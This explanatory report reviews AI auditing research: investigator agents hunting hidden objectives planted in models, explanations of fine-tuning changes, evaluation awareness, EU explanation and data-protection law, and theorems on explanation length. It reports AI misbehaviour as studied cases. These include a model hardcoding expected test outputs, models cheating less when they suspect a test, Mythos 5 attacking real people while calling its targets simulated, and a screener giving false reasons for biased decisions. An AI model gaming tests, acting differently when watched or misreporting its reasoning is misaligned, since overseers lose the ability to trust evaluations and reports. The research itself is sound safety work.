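| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The five tools that read or changed activations did less well than the assisted tools. They were honesty steering, a second kind of steering, a sparse autoencoder, an "activation oracle" (a language model trained to describe activations in words), and a method that shows which words an intermediate layer already favours. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, they changed it by less than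 one point. Where the secrecy training was stronger, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

The sparse autoencoder helped most with the model that opposes AI regulation. With chat alone, the investigator identified this opposition in 1 of 16 attempts. With the sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 of 16, after active features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. A global method should help in this way, since the features came from the target's activations on general questions and suggested a subject that the investigator would otherwise have missed. But the investigator succeeded in 14 attempts with the activation oracle, and in 15 each with assisted text completion and assisted prefilling. The model was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used while developing their tools, so the result may be better than an auditor would get on an unfamiliar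 model.

Memorisation probably explains much of the assisted tools' success. With text completion, the investigator identified the behaviour in 86.6% of attempts on document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training and 82.6% with the stronger. These models had learned their behaviour from raw text, so given a suitable opening, they may write another document about PRISM-4. The model that praises Anthropic's researchers did something similar. When user sampling made it write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies and found the favouritism. None of the activation tools helped with that model.

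So the most successful method was closer to searching the training data than to explaining how the model works. A company auditing its own model could search the data directly if it knew what to look for, but an outside auditor usually can't.

The advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. Nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

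### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues first tested the tools on their own, by checking whether their output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test didn't always help the investigator.

Sometimes the investigator hardly used these tools. In two thirds of the attempts where it had basic text completion, it never tried it. With prefilling, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway.

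Other tools distracted the investigator. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. With Petri's transcripts, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone. The number of attempts in which it identified the behaviour rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 across the four models that defer too much to users, but fell from 60 to 37 out of 64 across the four that withhold information to protect animals.

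The investigator could also have the right evidence but miss its meaning. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the expected test results and presenting it as a full solution. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating.

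Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how a tool is set up for the investigator matters as much as the technique behind it, though this may become less true as AI agents improve. Even for a better investigator, an accurately labeled feature is only a clue. The investigator still has to guess which of a model's millions of features matter and then design a test.

### Explaining what training changed

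An auditor who has a copy of the model from before the suspicious training can compare the two versions. In work that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of texts). The agent inferred what that training was about more accurately than methods that only prompted the model.

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that the difference between two versions of a model needs its own explanation. A complete description of the bank's loan rule would show that the model subtracts 10 for district D, but not whether last month's update introduced the subtraction or it had been there for years.

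They call the earlier version M_pre and the later one M_post, and choose a measure B of some behaviour. A behavioural shift has occurred if

|B(M_post) − B(M_pre)| > ε

where ε is the smallest change that matters for the purpose. Suppose B is the percentage of urgent medical questions for which a model tells the user to get help immediately, and ε is 10 points. A rise from 85% to 90% isn't a shift, but a fall from 90% to 20% is. The explanation has to cover both versions and what was done between them.

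Ciaperoni and colleagues tried this on several small models, mainly a version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on bad medical advice that played down symptoms. The original recommended urgent care for 29% of 93 urgent prompts, and the fine-tuned version did so significantly less often (the 95% confidence interval for the fall is 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points). A "placebo" version fine-tuned on correct medical advice showed no significant change, so the fall wasn't an effect of medical training in general. The experiments on erasing race from CV screening had no such control.

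For one prompt about a mild headache, integrated gradients gave "headache" the highest score in the fine-tuned model. But when the researchers subtracted the original model's scores, they found that the influence of "mild" had grown most, so someone who looked only at the fine-tuned model would have picked the wrong word as the sign of what had changed. The increase for "mild" ranked first in three repetitions of the training.

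The activations gave a similar result. Ciaperoni and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on both versions, so that the two shared a dictionary, and listed the 20 features whose average activity had changed most. Eight had become less active, and none of those eight was among the 20 most active features of the fine-tuned model, so an auditor studying that model alone would have had no reason to notice them. The labels are harder to interpret. A feature for "acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures" became less active, while one for "poisoning, overdose and traumatic injury emergencies" became more active, although the two labels seem to describe nearly the same thing.

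To test for causation, the researchers copied the original model's activations into the fine-tuned one at the third-to-last layer, where the two differed most. This raised the fine-tuned model's rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 points. Copying in the opposite direction lowered the original's rate by 18.3 points, and copying at an early layer had no significant effect. Like the edits that stopped models from reciting text, these results don't show where the change begins, which could be in an earlier layer.

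Comparison also has a blind spot. If both versions have the same hidden objective, subtracting one from the other removes it.

### Models that suspect a test

All behavioural audits assume that a model acts under test as it does in use. This assumption is becoming less safe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in December that several properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving model are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical version, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than anticipated. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

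A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else, so the suspicion matters for an audit only if it changes the model's actions. Anthropic looked for evidence of this inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the procedure at length from the system card for Mythos 5.2, a document on the model's tests and risks. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts from inside the model connect awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

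The 43% figure doesn't measure whether suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. As cheema objects, the system card gives little or no estimate of either, so a reader can't tell how far to discount the other results. The discount should be small if models that suspect a test are merely more careful about wording, but very large if they drop a harmful plan.

A small outside experiment gives some idea of how large the effect might be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task built to tempt them into cheating, with and without a sentence in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% and 53%. The result is also relevant to Mythos 5.2, because Fable 5.2 is the same underlying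 model with stricter safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). But it comes from a couple of days' work on one change to one prompt, chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests, and peralice calls it very tentative.

In that experiment, awareness of a test made the model look better than it was. Such awareness can also seem to excuse bad behaviour. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

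An auditor who believed the written reasoning would conclude that the model had made an honest mistake about where it was. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because written reasoning often leaves out what drove a decision.

### Internal evidence before release

Readouts from inside a model are attractive for this purpose because they may reveal a suspicion that does not appear in the model's output. Anthropic now includes them in its pre-release assessments, alongside automated audits, outside testing by AISI and observations from trial use. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, lists auditing before release as one of three kinds of oversight, along with monitoring during use and investigation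 after an incident.

It is hard to tell how much the internal evidence contributes to the final judgment, because Anthropic's argument that its models are safe enough to release has many parts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that a severe and pervasive fault is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It supports this with four narrower claims about experience with earlier models, experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", the way Anthropic trained the models in question, and the results of its alignment assessment. The limitations it lists include that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some faults that appear only in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

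In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes this to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating therefore changed because of something models had done, and no evidence from features or circuits had been strong enough to change it earlier. The rating for Mythos 5.2 in November was still low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed outside review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with this rating.

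Internal readouts also need checking. In AuditBench, researchers can compare every guess with the behaviour they planted, but with a released model they have little to compare against. Nobody knows the true share of transcripts in which Mythos 5.2 acted on a suspicion, so the 43% could be too high or too low. The increase from earlier models is more informative than the 43% itself, if the tools work equally well on all four models.

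### Whether planted objectives are easier to find

The main objection to all these audits, which Sheshadri and colleagues raise themselves, is that a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Their models learned each behaviour in a short, separate round of training on a single theme. Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. An objective that emerged gradually over months of varied training could be spread over far more of the model, with no set of documents for the model to recite and no clean earlier version to compare it with.

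But Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, and a model with an accidental fault may have had no such training. Some faults also show up in ordinary conversation, and here chat alone was enough to find flattery reliably. The objection is strongest for a capable model that has learned to conceal an aim without being taught to, which is also the case where a mistake would matter most.

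The spread of results within AuditBench makes it hard to guess how an audit of such a model would go. Assisted text completion identified 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models, while the average over all tools in the hardest group was 22.2%. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes. If the audit would find 86.6% of hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the chance to

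(0.1 × 0.134) / (0.1 × 0.134 + 0.9) ≈ 1.5%

If the audit would find only 22.2%, the same clean result lowers the chance to about 8%, which hardly justifies doing the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their groups, if any, resembles a future model with a natural objective. They recommend testing tools on many kinds of planted behaviour, since a tool that works on only one kind could give auditors false confidence.

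## What European law requires to be explained, and to whom

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. The dispute over what the credit agency had to tell her reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided on 27 February, the court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data.

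The system was a credit score calculated from personal details, not a language model, but nothing in the ruling limits it to simple formulas. The right it describes is to a local explanation. European law also imposes duties that concern a whole system, but the resulting information goes mostly to public authorities and other companies, not to the people affected.

### The phone contract

The agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had told the customer that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, which included a score, suggested that her credit was very good, so its explanation didn't seem to describe the calculation that had decided her case. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency hadn't explained enough. The agency gave no further explanation, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

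She went back to court, where an expert listed the minimum she would need: the data used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let her check that this information was true, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated for other people by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

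The customer's right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in important decisions that a machine makes alone, so that they can contest them. The Court of Justice ruled that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and that the agency must tell her even if the calculation is complex. A complicated formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because she couldn't follow it. The court didn't adopt the expert's list, and suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the agency had used a calculation other than the one it described, it would have to explain the difference.

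The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The court also held that EU law rules out an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A judge could therefore examine the other customers' scores even if the woman seeking the explanation never saw them.

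### If a language model decides

The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, which would be hard to get from a language model. The easiest explanation to provide is the reasoning the model wrote, but in CV screening this reasoning never mentioned the race or gender that had shifted the decisions. A company that gave an applicant such reasoning could unknowingly be giving a false account of the decision.

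Counterfactuals are safer because the company can test them by running the model again on a changed application. It should run each version many times, since the model's answers vary at random. If the model approves the application in 10 of 100 runs with the applicant's real address and in 80 of 100 with a different one, the address affects the decision.

A true counterfactual can leave out the important fact. In the loan example, the bank refuses an applicant from district D who earns 45. It could correctly tell him that he would have got the loan with an income of 50, or that he would have got it at his present income in any other district. Only the second statement gives him grounds to complain of discrimination. The ruling offers some protection because he must be able to understand which of his data the bank used, including his district. But a language model uses every word of the application,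 so a list of the data used could be the whole application. He needs to know which parts affected the decision, and the bank may not know that unless it has tested them.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. If a model ranks job candidates and a recruiter makes the final choice, the right may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is worded more broadly. It covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

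The high-risk systems in question are nearly all those listed in the act's Annex III, which includes systems used in employment, education and access to essential services. The list also includes credit scoring of individuals, except for fraud detection (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a customer in the Austrian case would still rely on the GDPR.

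An employer could probably meet much of this duty without looking inside the model. It could tell a rejected candidate that the model ranked her in the bottom third, that the recruiter read only the top third, and that the ranking depended heavily on management experience. The first two statements are facts about the procedure, but the employer would have to test the third because it is a claim about the model.

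### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a law postponing many of them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses €68 million to €204 million, according to a parliamentary briefing by Niestadt (2026), *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Non-governmental organisations disputed the need for the postponement.

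The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It postpones the application of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (those in Annex III) and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Article 86 isn't in those sections or in the list of new dates. Going by the wording, it has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the date also given on the page for *Article 86* at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

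Article 86, however, may apply to almost no systems at first. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk have also been postponed, and the amended Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes organisations that use a system, and the exemption refers to the whole act. Read literally, it excludes nearly every system now in use from Article 86 until at least December 2027. A court might read it more narrowly, since the recital explaining the exemption mainly concerns manufacturers' obligations and certification. Until that is settled, a candidate rejected by a recruiter who relied on a model's ranking may have no secure right to an explanation under either law.

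### Duties about the whole system

The other duties don't depend on anyone complaining about a decision. This table sets them beside the two individual rights.

| Duty | Who gets the information | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person concerned | How a fully automated decision used their data | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person concerned | The system's role and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026 on the wording |
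| AI Act, Articles 10 and 11 | Mainly authorities | Checks of data for bias; technical documentation | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Authorities and companies building on the model; the public gets a summary of the training data | How a general-purpose model was trained and tested | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones |

Under Article 10, a company that supplies a high-risk system must examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty is global, but it concerns the data more than the model. Karvonen and Marks found race gaps that grew when the prompt described a real employer, and it's hard to see how anyone could have predicted that from the training data. A company that builds a CV screener on someone else's language model may not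 have access to most of that data.

General-purpose models, which include most large language models, have their own rules. Their suppliers must document training, testing and evaluation results, and give information to companies that build on the model. The most capable models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk, also need evaluations that include deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the amendment leaves these rules in force. None of these rules requires suppliers to describe how a model works internally, so test results and other summaries of behaviour may be enough.

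A bank can test its model for bias by swapping names on invented applications, without knowing anybody's ethnicity. But to find out how the model treats real applicants, the bank needs to know which of them belong to a minority, and the GDPR strictly limits the use of such data. The amendment adds Article 4a, which permits this use for detecting and correcting bias, under tight conditions. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't suffice, so the bank would have to show why invented applications weren't enough. The article also extends the permission to systems that aren't high-risk, but expressly creates no obligation to test them.

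Authorities that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation for high-risk systems through the bodies that supervise the market. A rejected applicant has no such access under Article 86. If she suspects that a model disadvantages women in general, she has to persuade an authority to look into it.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

If a model contains personal data, the GDPR regulates even storing the model, and people may be able to demand that the developer erase their details from it. Otherwise, those rights cover only the training data, users' inputs and the model's outputs.

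Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, took the second view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024). It argued that a model breaks a name such as "Mia Müller" into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and stores only how fragments tend to follow one another. Unlike a vehicle identification number, which refers to one car and so indirectly to its owner, a fragment such as "ller" doesn't refer to anyone. The authority accepted that attackers had extracted training text from some models. But it argued that the legal definition of personal data counts only lawful means of identification that don't take disproportionate effort, whereas extraction usually takes expertise, money and access to the training data for comparison, and might be illegal.

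The argument from fragments is weak because the individual characters in an ordinary text file also refer to nobody, yet together they can give information about a person. Models can reproduce long training passages word for word, so they sometimes store much more than general patterns of language. The argument from effort is better, but it depends on the model and the methods available, both of which change. A woman who sees her own phone number in an answer can also recognise it without the training data.

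In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, rejected any general rule that trained models are anonymous. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
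- that someone could obtain such data by questioning the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Both likelihoods must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data, given all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Cost, time, technology and access to the model all count. The same weights could be anonymous on a company's internal server but not once anyone can download them. The opinion also mentions data that a model infers statistically, so an email address guessed from a person's name might count even if the model had stored no copy.

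Because the test covers every person, finding no leaks in even a large sample isn't enough. Suppose a developer picks 10,000 people at random from the training data, tries to extract their details from the model and gets nothing. This result is still compatible with a leak rate of up to about 0.03%, since at that rate a sample of 10,000 would contain no leaks 5% of the time. If the training data covers 100 million people, that rate would expose about 30,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that nobody has a better attack, and the EDPB warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. It asks authorities to also look at other evidence, such as how the developer filtered the data and whether it used differential privacy. A developer who can't document effective measures may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

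The opinion guides national authorities but doesn't bind the courts. In May 2025, a court in Cologne considered Meta's plan to train its models on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users. According to the law firm Freshfields (2025), the court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest that users' rights didn't override. The case concerned whether the training was lawful, a separate question from whether the finished model contains personal data. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, the law professor Pesch (2025) criticises the judgment for relying on unsupported assertions and not addressing the model itself.

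Pesch also reports, citing two unnamed sources, that the Hamburg authority expressly abandoned its view at the Cologne hearing. Pesch considers publicly available general-purpose models to be personal data because researchers keep extracting details about at least some people from them, and a question as simple as "Who is …?" can be enough. The Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in summer 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

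### Which duties current methods can meet

Repeated counterfactual tests are the best available way to explain a language model's decision to the person affected. The company has to keep the exact model, prompt and settings to run them, because a later version may decide differently. The tests show what would have changed the result, and the Court of Justice indicated that this can be enough for a credit score. It's less clear that this would be enough for a model whose procedure nobody can describe. Attribution graphs come closer to describing the procedure the model used, but they fail too often for a company to rely on them.

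Paired tests and real outcomes can provide evidence about discrimination based on any factor someone thinks to check, but no current method can establish that no factor has been missed.

The claim that a model is anonymous is the hardest to support. Extracting one person's details from the model can disprove it, but neither extraction tests nor edits that make the model recite less of its training data can prove it for everyone in that data. Differential privacy offers a guarantee, but a developer has to plan for it before training, and the guarantee is weaker for a person whose details appear in many records.

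## A proof that a complete explanation of a capable model cannot be short

An open model's source code and weights are, in one sense, a complete explanation of its behaviour, but they are too long to read. Even at 4 bits per weight, a small model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 billion bits, and Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading day and night would get through only about 4 billion bits of text in a year. In May 2026 they proved that better methods can't completely solve this problem. Their theorem covers every kind of written explanation, while the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers certain feature attribution methods.

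According to the theorem, four conditions can't all hold at once: the task is complex, the model does it well, people can understand the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. Any three of them can hold together. The first three examples in the table come from a talk by Suzuki and Wang.

| Condition dropped | Example |
|---|---|
| Complex task | The model only has to repeat the prompt, and "it repeats the prompt" explains everything it does |
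| Good performance | The model answers every question with "I am an AI", which is equally easy to explain |
| Understandable explanation | The explanation is the source code and the weights |
| Complete faithfulness | The explanation covers only part of the model's behaviour |

An explanation is "completely faithful" here if a fixed program can compute from it, to any precision, the probability that the model gives to every possible output. It doesn't have to say what caused those outputs. For example, a table of the probabilities of every possible answer to "36+59=" would be completely faithful for that prompt, although it wouldn't mention the separate paths for the size and the last digit. The theorem can also cover a model's inner workings if the activations count as part of the output.

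### Perplexity and Kolmogorov complexity

Suzuki and Wang measure performance by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability Q(y|x) that the model gives to the right answer y to a question x. If the probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and its logarithm to base 2 is 3 bits. (The perplexities in the memorisation experiments were averages per token, whereas this one is for the whole answer.)

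The proof measures the complexity of the task by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because one line of code can print them. A thousand digits chosen at random almost certainly have a complexity of about 3,322 bits, because no program can do much better than store the digits. The theorem uses a conditional version, C(y|x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the answer y given the question x. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every text.

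### Why the explanation has to be long

The main result is an inequality between averages over questions and their right answers:

average of [−log₂ Q(y|x)] + average of [L·|e| + 2 log₂(L·|e| + 1)] ≥ average of C(y|x) + c

Here e is a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on question x, |e| is its length in characters, and L is the maximum number of bits per character (7 for plain English text). The second logarithm is small, about 40 bits for an explanation of a million bits. The constant c is negative and the same for every model and question. In words, apart from small terms, the log perplexity plus the length of the explanation must be at least the complexity of the right answer.

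The proof treats the explanation as a tool for compressing answers. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the right answer to a receiver who already has the question:

1. The sender transmits the explanation. From it, the receiver computes the model's probability for every possible answer.
2. Both of them divide a line of length 1 into segments, one for each possible answer, in an agreed order. Each segment is as long as the answer's probability.
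3. The sender transmits enough binary digits to pick out the right answer's segment. This takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) digits, so a segment of length 1/8 takes about three, plus a few extra.

The explanation, the digits and a fixed decoding program together form a program that turns the question into the answer. This program can't be shorter than C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that does so. If the model predicts the answer well, the sender needs few digits, so most of the information has to be in the explanation.

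### Whether the bound excludes a book

The table applies the inequality to a perfect model on three tasks, leaving out the small terms.

| Task | Complexity of the right answer | Log perplexity | Minimum explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the prompt | Almost 0 | 0 | Almost nothing |
| Produce 1,000 new random digits each time | About 3,322 bits | 3,322 bits | Almost nothing |
| Recite one fixed list of 1,000 random digits | About 3,322 bits | 0 | About 3,322 bits, or 475 characters |

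The bound requires a long explanation only if the right answer is both complex and predictable for the model. Suzuki and Wang prove that the required length can be arbitrarily large, but their example, which resembles the last row, is a single question whose only right answer is a long string without a pattern. Ordinary questions usually have many acceptable answers, so some of the complexity is the kind in the second row, which requires no explanation. Suzuki and Wang don't calculate the bound for any real model. They hypothesize that real tasks are complex, citing as support that nobody could generate good text before large models existed.

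For a single answer, the bound can't be high, because a program can always store the answer and print it. An answer of 500 tokens, or about 370 words, takes up roughly 14,500 bits in plain characters. At a perplexity of 19 per token, which OLMo-2 7B scored on ordinary text before editing, the log perplexity is about 2,100 bits. The theorem therefore requires the explanation to supply at most 12,400 bits, or about 320 words. The true minimum is probably much lower, since English text compresses well. For one answer of ordinary length, the theorem rules out a very short complete explanation but not one as long as a book.

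Suzuki and Wang note that the same bound applies to a global explanation, which has to work for every question. The proof gives a much stronger result if the sender transmits the answers to many questions, because the sender only has to send the global explanation once. Suppose a model can recite a million random ten-digit phone numbers when given their owners' names. Each number has a complexity of about 33 bits, so a complete explanation of the model needs at least 33 million bits, or 4.7 million characters. That is the length of about eight books of 100,000 words.

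The phone numbers themselves would take up most of that length. "The model has memorised a million phone numbers" is an incomplete explanation, but an auditor concerned about privacy would learn more from it than from the eight books.

The bound is weakest for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to interview a candidate. Each decision has a complexity of at most about one bit, so for a million decisions the bound requires an explanation of no more than a million bits, or about 25,000 words. A compressed list of the decisions would be nearly that short, but it would not explain how the model made them.

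The constant c also weakens the bound, because it includes an allowance for the program that interprets the explanation. The more that program already contains, the larger this allowance is. If the program contains an atlas, "the model gives the capital listed in the atlas" can be a complete explanation of how a model answers questions about capitals. Human readers also know a great deal already, so an explanation written for them can leave out much of what they know.

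### Short, long and understandable

The theorem is about length, and Suzuki and Wang treat shortness only as a necessary condition for understanding, so a short explanation can still be incomprehensible. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that Kolmogorov complexity assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. A short program can print the digits of pi for ever, but a person who reads it can't work out the ten-thousandth digit without a long calculation.

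Suzuki and Wang also assume that an excessively long explanation is not understandable, whatever it contains. They argue that a long but regular explanation would have a shorter version. The assumption is reasonable for someone who has to take in the whole explanation. But people use encyclopedias and legal codes without reading them in full, and software can search texts too long for anyone to read. A long explanation with a good index could answer many of an auditor's questions.

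### What this means for governance

Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations will never be completely faithful, and that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. This is good advice, although the theorem only supports it for tasks complex enough that the bound requires a long explanation. It would also change little in European law, since the Court of Justice asked for an explanation that the Austrian customer could understand, not a complete one.

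The advice could do harm if companies used it to excuse false explanations as incomplete ones. Claude gave reasons for treating Tamika Williams and Todd Baker differently, but their CVs were identical and the reasons applied equally to both, so its explanation was false as well as incomplete. The theorem doesn't make false explanations unavoidable.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a short, true answer to a narrow question. For example, "Changing a man's name to a woman's raises the approval rate by 3 percentage points on these applications" can be exactly right. Nobody could compute the model's other outputs from that sentence, so it isn't completely faithful and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Likewise, "the model subtracts 10 for applicants from district D" could be true of a model with billions of weights that also writes poetry.

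Without a complete explanation, an auditor can't be sure that nothing is missing. Ten true statements about a hiring model may omit an eleventh about age. Even a complete explanation wouldn't necessarily help, since the weights are complete and the bias is still hard to find in them. An auditor needs true answers to the right questions, and the theorem doesn't limit how many of those answers an auditor can get.

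Suzuki and Wang leave open how short an almost complete explanation could be. Their theorem gives a partial answer because it holds for every model, including a surrogate. An explanation that lets people predict complex answers as well as the original model does is itself a complete description of a good model, so it must meet the same bound. A short surrogate for a complex task must therefore perform worse than the original model.

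### Related limits

Rao (2025) proved a simpler limit in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. An explanation that gave the same output as the model on every input would be a program for the model's behaviour, so it couldn't be shorter than the shortest such program. Any explanation much simpler than the model must therefore be wrong on at least one input. The proof doesn't show how many inputs are affected or whether they matter.

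Rao also shows that, with the same limit on length, the best local explanation is on average at least as accurate as the best global one, if accuracy is measured by the largest error on any input covered. Rao further argues that local explanations can be far shorter for models whose output changes smoothly. The proof works for neighbourhoods so small that the output hardly changes, where one number is enough to describe it. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof assumes a program that returns the right value in each region, but it doesn't count the space needed to store those values.

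From these results, Rao derives a trilemma for regulators, who can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once. Error again means the worst error on any input, so an explanation that gets one decision in a billion wrong fails, even though its average error would be negligible for most purposes.

Rao's practical proposal is more useful. A regulator would specify the purpose of an explanation, the inputs it must cover and how much error it may have, with stricter limits for riskier uses. For the bank, the regulator could require a one-page rule that matches at least 99% of decisions on applicants from district D. The surrogate from the loan example ignores the district. It matches 98.8% of decisions overall but would fail this requirement because it gets 12% of the decisions on district D applicants wrong.

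The surrogate's accuracy also depends on who applies. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) proves that if an explanation is systematically wrong in some region of inputs, a shift in the inputs towards that region will expose the error. If district D's share of applicants rose from 10% to 50% and incomes there stayed the same, the surrogate's agreement with the bank's model would fall from 98.8% to 94%.

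Li also argues that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability isn't fundamental. In tests on customer churn, patient survival and clicks on a live-streaming platform, a system that wrote explanations and used them to make predictions was more accurate than the alternatives. This doesn't contradict Suzuki and Wang, because Li calls an explanation faithful if it matches the real relationships in the data, whether or not it describes how a particular model works.

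Explanatory optimism is a more hopeful conjecture, which *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) attributes to Ayonrinde and Jaburi. It holds, roughly, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligence. This could be true even if every complete explanation is too long to read, because understanding most of the important behaviour may not require knowing the million phone numbers.

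### The difficulty of finding any faithful explanation

The theorem is about whether a short, complete explanation can exist, but researchers usually can't find even a partial explanation they know to be true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that an analysis may identify one pathway behind a behaviour without showing whether others contribute. Most methods for finding circuits also explain only a single token, and behaviour that develops over a long answer is much harder to trace.

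Checking a proposed circuit is also difficult, because the standard test changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. The test replaces the signals from the rest of the model and measures whether the circuit still produces the same behaviour. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that such tests can rank a worse circuit above a better one. In 100 selected cases of persistent misranking, restoring some of the original signals reversed the order in 96.

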